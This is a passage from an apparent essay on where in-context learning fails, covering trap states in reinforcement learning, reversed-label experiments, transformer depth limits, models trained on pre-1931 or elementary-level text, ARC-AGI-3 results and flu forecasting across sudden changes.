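A wrong forecast need not affect later rounds, but a wrong action can remove the learner's later options. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state after which regret grows at least in proportion to time. In its example, action a earns 1 in every round, while action b leads to a state where no action ever earns anything. A second environment swaps the effects of a and b.

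The learner cannot tell the two environments apart before its first action. If it chooses b first with probability q, its expected loss over T rounds is at least qT in the original environment and at least (1 − q)T in the other. The larger of these is at least T/2, or 500 points in 1,000 rounds. A learner that chooses wrongly finds out immediately which environment it is in, but can no longer use this knowledge.

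Hedge's guarantee does not apply here, because it assumes that the learner's choice in one round does not affect later rounds. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, either assume that there are no traps or let the learner start again after each episode. Random exploration may be acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery, because, as Kosoy points out, algorithms that rely on it eventually enter every trap they encounter.

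Her remedy is an advisor. The learner keeps a list of possible environments and acts on its own when the action is safe in all those that remain plausible. Otherwise, the advisor acts. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action at least occasionally. Ignoring constants, a learner that plans over 10,000 rounds has a total regret of about 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and defers to the advisor about ten times. Over 100 million rounds, its regret falls to about 0.01 per round and it defers about a hundred times.

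*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that earlier methods without outside help needed strong assumptions, such as a safe policy known from the start or regular resets. Their guarantees also cover only the average chance of catastrophe per round, and an average of 0.1% makes at least one catastrophe almost certain in 10,000 rounds. With a mentor, the total chance of catastrophe under the paper's algorithm approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to learners that must also earn high rewards, in environments with infinitely many states. The learner needs the mentor less and less often.

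In all these results, the learner avoids the trap because somebody else already knows where it is. More training can provide the same knowledge if the training tasks contain similar traps with similar warning signs. More context helps only if it arrives before the learner acts, and updating the weights afterwards is too late.

### Tasks to which training gave little weight

The remaining failures depend on the learner. As with the two-headed coin, an ideal Bayesian adapter is slow to recognise a task that was rare in training, and it may never adapt to one that was absent. A longer context therefore helps only if the task's prior probability is above zero. Training on the task, or updating the model's weights on examples of it, can raise that probability.

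Putnam's argument shows that every in-context learner must fail on some tasks, however much it is trained. A Bayesian forecaster that gave positive weight to every sequence a computer can generate would eventually learn to predict all of them, which no computable forecaster can do. Which tasks a learner fails on depends on its training.

### New tasks that look like familiar ones

A new task can also resemble a familiar one so closely that the learner's prior overrides the examples. Suppose somebody labels good film reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive". A learner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the words have their usual meanings. Because reviews can be ambiguous and labels can be mistakes, it treats each reversed example as only four times as likely if the labels are swapped than if they are not. After five examples, the two possibilities are about equally probable, since 4⁵ is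 1,024. After ten, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the swap.

Early experiments with reversed labels suggested that small models could hardly adapt at all. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed all the labels in the examples and measured accuracy against the normal labels. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because it mostly followed the examples, while the accuracy of small models fell only slightly. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models learned reversed labels more slowly than arbitrary ones, and suggested that their preference from training might be permanent.

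Small models still have this difficulty. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, given eight examples with reversed labels, followed the reversal on only about 52% of film reviews.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use labelled examples. Middle layers store the class of each example sentence at the position of its label. Later layers compare the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the matching label. The usual meaning of the label words influences the answer separately, and the two influences can conflict.

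Ma, Chen and colleagues measured the same conflict in larger models. They replaced some of the equal-sided beams with unequal-sided beams that followed the swapped formula. When all five examples contradicted the names, the median score was −0.24, compared with −0.86 for inputs with neutral names. The weight of the prior, or the share of the prediction due to the names rather than the examples, ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. It also varied by formula. For soil strength, the models followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

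As the number of contradicting examples rose to 20, the weight of the prior fell towards zero, so in these tasks the prior overrode the examples only temporarily. For four of the five models, a Bayesian calculation fitted to the results for zero to five contradicting examples also predicted the results for larger numbers well. A strong prior slows a model down when the names are wrong, but it was useful when the examples left the question open. In those cases, the typical error was 17% for Gemini 3 Flash and 46% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

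Models similarly struggle when the definitions of labels change. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) reassigned the definitions in instructions for labelling text but left the examples unchanged, and the models did poorly under the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised the F₁ score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, by 0.11 to 0.40, but in ten of twelve comparisons the score remained significantly lower than under the original definitions. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can also help image-processing models overcome what they learned in training.

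More varied training can weaken the prior. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes extra training in which arbitrary symbols replaced meaningful labels. This training included no reversed labels, yet it made the models better at following them. On average, though, they still did no better than random guessing.

Updating a model's weights on the task itself can do more than in-context learning alone. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) reversed the answers to questions about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. Gemma-2 27B, an open model from Google, performed poorly with only examples in its context. It did much better after fine-tuning (further training on the examples), and better still when the researchers also stated in the prompt that the answers were reversed.

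### Patterns too long for the context or too costly to compute

Suppose a sequence of 10,000 random bits repeats forever. If a learner's context contains only the last 4,000 bits, it never includes the previous occurrence of the bit to be predicted, so the learner can't distinguish a task where that bit is 0 from one where it is 1. A context of at least 10,000 bits or an external memory solves the problem, and weight updates may too, if the network can store the bits in its weights.

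In other cases the context contains everything necessary, but the network cannot compute the answer. In the shell game, somebody hides a ball under a cup and then repeatedly swaps the cups. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers before each output, however many swaps there were. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that such a network cannot follow the hardest versions of this game for arbitrarily long sequences, provided that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, while NC¹ allows the depth to grow slowly with input length. Most computer scientists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

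If they do differ, every such network gives a wrong answer for some long series of exchanges. More examples and weight updates don't change this, since neither adds layers. But a model can write down the position of the ball after each exchange, which makes each step easy. According to *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can simulate any logical circuit with T gates.

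That result is about what a network can do with suitable weights, which training may not find. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a theorem by Kraus and colleagues showing that, under certain assumptions about learning, transformers cannot learn a problem outside TC⁰ in a way that carries over to longer inputs, even when they write out their reasoning.

### Skills that training never supplied

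A network may be large enough for a task and have a long enough context, but still lack a skill the task requires. Bornschein and colleagues tested this by giving models strings of 20 binary digits and asking them to state, after each digit, whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. With 300 examples in its context, Gemma-2 27B got barely 2% of the strings completely right. After fine-tuning on about 100 examples, it got all of them right, and about 30 examples were enough when fine-tuning was combined with examples in the context. Fine-tuning changed the network's weights but added no layers, so the network was already large enough and had failed only because its weights were unsuitable.

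Their results on 23 varied reasoning tasks show a similar difference. When the number of available examples increased from 30 to usually 150, the model's average accuracy went from 64.6% to 64.2% with examples in the context only, and from 62.6% to 72.6% with fine-tuning only. Combining both gave the highest accuracy, 72.3% with 30 examples and 81.8% with the larger number.

But weight updates need enough data to supply the missing skill. Fine-tuning improved English-to-Kurdish translation only slightly, and additional sentence pairs made hardly any difference. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the model mainly used what it had learned about Kurdish in its original training, and that their examples were too few to add much.

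The type of update matters too. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it needs some successes first. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 0.1% chance of including a success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reviews earlier work in which reinforcement learning improved models' first answers but rarely enabled them to solve problems that the original model could not solve even in many attempts.

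### The same failures in a simple rule and in a person

The recency heuristic has the same weaknesses. It cannot distinguish tasks with the same past or foresee a sudden change, it fails when outcomes alternate, and someone who acts on its forecasts can fall into a trap. The in-context learner's failures are therefore no reason to prefer simple rules in an unstable world.

The heuristic usually does worse than a network on failures that depend on the learner. It only copies one past observation, so it always predicts no change, even after fifty weeks of perfect alternation. Its advantage is that anyone can work out beforehand where it will fail, which isn't possible with a large network.

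People cannot avoid the logical failures either, and their habits can override new evidence, as when a British visitor to France looks the wrong way before crossing the road. Their memory is limited, but they can work on paper and take more time over a hard problem. More importantly, they can practise a skill they lack and remember what they have learned.

An in-context learner with fixed weights forgets what it has learned when the context ends. If a task had a weight of 1/1000 in training, an ideal adapter may lose about 10 bits each time it meets that task, or about 1,000 bits across 100 separate conversations. A learner that remembered the first conversation would incur most of this loss only once. Software can copy notes from earlier conversations into the prompt, which in effect lengthens the context. The fixed weights therefore cause the two failures peculiar to in-context learning,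 which are this repeated loss and the inability to gain a missing skill through practice.

In the table, the first four kinds affect every learner, and the other four depend on the learner's training or design.

| Kind of novelty | Cause of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks with the same context | The learner gets the same input but needs different answers | An observation that separates the tasks; training only changes which one the learner gets right |
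| A change after the last observation | The past fits both change and no change | An early sign of the change; otherwise, fast recovery |
| An environment that contradicts every forecast | The outcome depends on the forecast | Random guessing limits the average error to one half; training, context and weight updates do not remove the problem |
| A trap | The first wrong action removes later options | Knowledge in advance, resets or an advisor |
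| A task with little or no weight | Training rarely or never included it | Training or weight updates; more context if the weight is above zero |
| A task that looks like a familiar one | The prior outweighs the examples | More contradicting examples, a clear instruction, more varied training or weight updates |
| A pattern too long or too costly | The context is too short or the network has too few layers | A longer context or external memory; written reasoning steps |
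| A missing skill | The weights do not support a necessary step | Training or weight updates with enough suitable data |

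## Tests on language models whose training data has a known boundary

An adapter's chance of succeeding at a new task depends heavily on whether its training excluded the task or only included it rarely. For a language model trained on the web, nobody can tell which happened. Researchers who train small transformers on linear tasks know exactly what the networks have seen, but those networks learn only one narrow kind of task. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to behave as if its knowledge ended at an earlier date does not reliably remove what it learned about later years.

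Several groups have therefore trained language models from scratch on text with a boundary they fixed in advance, such as a date or a level of difficulty.

### Learning Python from a 1930 library

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

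Nobody had written a Python program by 1930, so writing one is a new task for talkie. Levine and colleagues tested this with HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They put a few randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples and estimated how many problems a model would solve at least once in 100 attempts. They repeated the test on paired models trained with increasing amounts of computation. The models trained on old text did far worse than those trained on the web, but improved slowly and steadily as computation increased.

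Every correct program was either one simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It reproduced the encoding function with a minus sign in place of a plus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but the test allowed 100 attempts, and a model that succeeds in only 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100. Some of the correct programs may therefore have been lucky edits. Books from before 1931 also explain ciphers and how to undo them, so the model may have recognised a familiar task in an unfamiliar notation. This success would then be similar to those on new tasks composed of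 familiar steps.

The web contains a great deal of code, so the modern twin was doing a familiar task, and the gap between the twins does not measure how well each of them adapts. The talkie-lm project warns in its software documentation that the two collections of text also differ significantly in subject matter. The old text is also full of scanning errors. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. On tests of general knowledge, removing the questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap between the twins, so the rest of that gap must have other causes.

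*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the reverse comparison, with 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Some require the model to supply a missing phrase or sentence. When models were scored by the probabilities they gave to possible answers, talkie chose correctly on 39.5% of these missing-text questions, its modern twin on 18.2%, and Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model more than five times as large, on 10.8%. So each twin did better on the tasks that its own training favoured, as we would expect if ability depends on Q. However, when the models had to write their answers freely, those trained only on historical text could not compete with commercial models. Free writing also depends on the ability to follow instructions, and Levine and colleagues had little suitable material from before 1931 for teaching it.

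Changing the weights seems to help more than putting examples in the context. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm trained talkie further on 100,000 records of attempts at software-engineering tasks. The model then solved 4.48% (about 20) of 446 problems from real software projects. The modern twin solved 5.75% (about 26) after the same training. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning can supply a skill that examples in the context cannot. But both scores are so low that a difference between the models would be hard to detect.

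### Surprise at later events

Levine and colleagues also measured how well talkie predicts descriptions of historical events. They calculated the model's logarithmic loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times*, in bits divided by the length of the text. The loss rises for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. They tested several historical models, including one of their own whose training text ends in 1913. The historical models had higher losses on events after their cutoffs, while Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model from Meta, had fairly even losses across the centuries. Luo and colleagues conclude that what the historical models learned reflects their intended cutoffs.

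These tests measure how far a model's prior has gone out of date, but not how well the model adapts, because the models were given no other text from the later period. A test of adaptation would put some newspaper pages from 1955 into talkie's context and measure how quickly its loss on other news from 1955 falls.

Some text from after 1930 also got into the training data, because some documents carry the wrong date and some old books have modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out such documents with a program that detects anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list some of his laws. The larger version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern data influenced its chat version further,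 because Levine and colleagues used a current language model to grade its answers during training.

A leak gives later topics a small positive weight where the designers intended zero, so talkie's failures are more informative than its successes. Any Python code that leaked into the training text would have raised talkie's score, which was still far below the twin's. Without any leaks, the jump in loss after 1930 would probably have been larger.

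### A model with an elementary-school education

A model trained on text from before 1931 has still read about calculus and physics. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, set the boundary by difficulty instead. They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens of text suitable for US elementary schools, from kindergarten to grade 5 (ages 5 to 11). They started with a large collection of educational web pages and filtered it in four steps:

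- They dropped pages on which more than 5% of the words are ones that people usually learn after the age of 12.
- They trained classifiers to estimate each page's school level, using labels that a language model had assigned according to the US curriculum, and kept only pages at elementary level.
- They dropped any page with notation such as exponents, square roots or algebraic equations.
- They had more text left than they needed, so they removed pages with words that are much more common in higher-level material.

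The filter is strict. On 460 passages from graded textbooks and reading lists, it kept none of the passages above grade 5 and about 35% of the rest. On another collection, it kept 2.48% of 6,000 higher-level passages. Li and colleagues read the passages it kept from that collection and found clearly advanced content in three.

They also trained a control model of the same size in the same way, but on unfiltered pages. They tested both models on mathematics problems generated from the US curriculum standards for each grade, then tried several ways of improving LittleLearner's results.

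| Change | Problems up to grade 5 | Problems beyond grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A larger network (from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters) | Large gains | Some gain in grades 6 and 7, almost none in grade 8 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Large gains | Small gains |
| Three worked examples in the context | Modest gains | No gain |
| A written explanation of the method in the context | No gain | No gain |

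The worked examples led the model to write shorter answers that looked more like the examples, but its answers to problems beyond grade 5 were not correct more often.

More attempts didn't close the gap either. Li and colleagues gave both models 1,024 attempts at each problem. In grade 8, LittleLearner solved fewer than half as many problems as the control according to the paper's main text, and about two-thirds as many according to its appendix. On either figure, it solved some problems from beyond its boundary. Both models stopped improving after roughly 100 attempts. If LittleLearner had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it would rise from 10% within 100 attempts to 64% within 1,024, so its results would have kept improving. For most of the problems it hadn't solved after roughly 100 attempts, its chance per attempt must have been much lower than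 0.1%.

Li and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with elementary problems only and with problems from all grades, and found no difference beyond grade 5. But they regularly limited the training problems to those that the current model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, which removed every problem it never solved, including any that required a skill it lacked. The earlier fine-tuning used only elementary material, so the experiment doesn't show what LittleLearner could learn from thousands of worked solutions to grade 8 problems.

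School grades are also a rough measure of what is new to a model. One grade 6 standard concerns equations, but a typical problem generated for it is to find how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414. This is grade 3 subtraction, so Li and colleagues excluded the standard. LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, even though children learn to divide by one-digit numbers first. Part of its improvement with size in grades 6 and 7 may therefore come from problems that were not really new to it. Grade 8 is a better test because none of its material is in the training text.

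### From small models to large ones

Li and colleagues acknowledge that abilities such as in-context learning may be weaker in a model with 5 billion parameters than in the largest ones. Their results support this caution, since worked examples brought LittleLearner only modest gains even on elementary problems. Its failure to benefit from examples beyond grade 5 is therefore weak evidence about a model that uses examples well. In the early experiments with reversed labels, for instance, a large model mostly followed the examples, while small ones hardly did.

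The control, whose training text had not been filtered, also did poorly. At 2 billion parameters, it solved only 4.6% of the problems beyond grade 5 on its first attempt, and LittleLearner solved 1.1%. Splitting numbers into single digits before the network processes them raised these figures to 10.3% and 1.8%. So these problems are hard for a model of this size even when its training text includes advanced material, and the way numbers are split can affect results as much as some of the training text does.

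The Python scores of the models trained on old text rose with scale, but LittleLearner's grade 8 results stayed near the bottom from 0.6 to 5 billion parameters. That eightfold range is too narrow to predict how a model a hundred times larger would perform. Strict filtering also makes the training text less varied, and in the experiments with linear tasks, networks learned a general solution only when their training tasks were varied enough. LittleLearner's training text may have fallen short of a similar threshold that a larger and more varied collection would pass.

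These models do support the more limited conclusion that, for at least some networks trained on real text, good results inside the boundary do not guarantee good results outside it. A developer who tested LittleLearner only on elementary problems would have found it about as good as the control.

Larger models with a known boundary would help settle the question. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a GPT-3-level successor to talkie and hoped to release it that summer. In June, talkie-lm's release list still contained only 13-billion-parameter models, and *Time Machine Experiments*, from September, describes talkie as one of the largest models of its kind. The supply of old text also limits how capable these models can become. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT from 2022.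 A later cutoff would provide more text, but fewer things would be new to the model.

### Eight months on ARC-AGI-3

The largest models have meanwhile made fast progress on tasks that were meant to be new to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out by trial and error what each action does and how to win. When the games launched in March, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of them, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

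The setup is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back to the game. Changing it added almost 30 points, so a low score on one setup doesn't prove that a model can't learn the games.

The rise from under 1% to 70.3% has at least two possible explanations. Newer models may be better at working out an unfamiliar game from what happens in it. Or their developers may have trained them on many more games of this kind, which would make the test games less unfamiliar. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but other measurements could:

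- Researchers could compare how quickly models improve within a game. Suppose two models each need 100 actions to finish five equally hard levels. One uses 20 actions on every level, and the other uses 60 on the first level and 10 on each of the rest. The first brought its skill with it, while the second acquired much of its skill during the game.
- The designers could build games on new principles after a model's training has ended. A better adapter should keep most of its score, while a model that owes its success to training on similar games should lose much of it.
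- They could keep the appearance of a familiar game but reverse what some actions do. As with reversed labels, a model that relies on its prior would go on making the usual moves.
- A developer could train two copies of a model, one of them without any interactive games, and test both. This is the design of the LittleLearner experiment. It would be very expensive for the largest models but feasible for medium-sized ones.

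If better adaptation explains the rise, the models need less of Q to stay the same than their predecessors did. They still rely on some regularities, such as an action that opened a door on one level also opening doors on the next. If wider training explains it, step 4 of the relocation argument is correct here, because the models succeeded only after Q grew to include the new tasks. But that took no more than eight months. Where developers can collect examples of a new kind of task and retrain, dependence on Q delays them. The delay does little harm when the tasks are puzzles, but an epidemic may be over before the new model is ready.

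### Why mathematics is a different kind of test

AI has also solved problems that no human had solved. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, 2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Nobody had found these solutions before, so the training data cannot have contained them, and such models can therefore do more than repeat their training data.

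Language models' successes in mathematics don't test the stable-world principle, because mathematical problems are as well-defined as a position in chess and the rules for a valid proof don't change from year to year. According to Gigerenzer's principle, complex algorithms do best in such conditions, so these successes are compatible with it.

The mix of problems that mathematicians work on changes, so a model may well face a Q′ that differs from Q. Two features of mathematics make this change easier to cope with than it is in flu forecasting. First, a fully stated problem has the same answer whenever anyone asks it, whereas the past course of an epidemic may be compatible with both a rise and a fall next week, however able the forecaster is. Second, a model can often check a proposed proof at once, so it can try a thousand approaches and keep the one that works, even if its prior made that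 approach improbable. A flu forecaster must commit to a forecast before it can find out whether the forecast was right.

### Forecasting across a break

A test of Gigerenzer's principle needs a domain, such as language, where the relation between past and future can change. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, reviews earlier research on how language models perform on text from after their training period. Work from 2021 found that their predictions get worse and that a larger model alone does not fix this. In 2022, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues measured the same effect on eight tasks and found that further training on newer text recovers only part of the lost performance. The models in these studies were much less capable than those of 2026, so the effect may be smaller now.

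None of these tests compares a model with a simple rule. The flu comparison tested a simple rule against Google's fixed formula, not against an adapter. Gigerenzer's principle and the case for meta-learning imply different results for a third kind of test, in which an adapter and the recency heuristic forecast the same series across a sudden change.

The adapter's training data must not include the outcome. A language model trained on the web up to 2025 may forecast the events of 2020 well because its training data describes them. Economists call this lookahead bias. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several families of models that avoid it. TiMaGPT, for example, consists of twelve small English models, each trained only on text from before a cutoff between 2011 and 2022. A model with a cutoff in 2019 could forecast the first months of the pandemic week by week, with each new figure added to its context.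 Researchers would still have to check for leaks. Luo and colleagues point out that even modern models' stated cutoffs can differ from their effective ones.

The result would also depend on how often the series changes. In Castle's example, the share of doctor visits due to flu jumps from 2% to 5%. If the weekly figures scatter around the current level with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, a model that has learned the level has a mean squared error of 0.25 in calm weeks, and the recency heuristic has one of 0.5. Both miss the jump itself. In the following week, the heuristic's mean squared error is back to 0.5. If the model treats the first high figure as a fluke and still forecasts 2%, its mean squared error that week is 9.25. The difference of 8.75 cancels the model's advantage from 35 calm weeks.

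Such a model would beat the heuristic in a two-year test with one jump and lose to it if the level jumped every six months. A study that reports only the average error over one period could therefore favour either method, depending on the period. It should report errors in calm weeks separately from errors in the weeks after a jump.

A forecaster can avoid this delay by giving jumps even a small probability. A jump of three points is six times the usual scatter, so the forecaster would recognise it from the first high figure and beat the heuristic in both tests. The networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on switching sources learned to allow for changes in this way, but from artificial sequences whose changes followed a known pattern. A flu forecaster could learn to do so only if the jumps in its training series were similar enough to the next real one.
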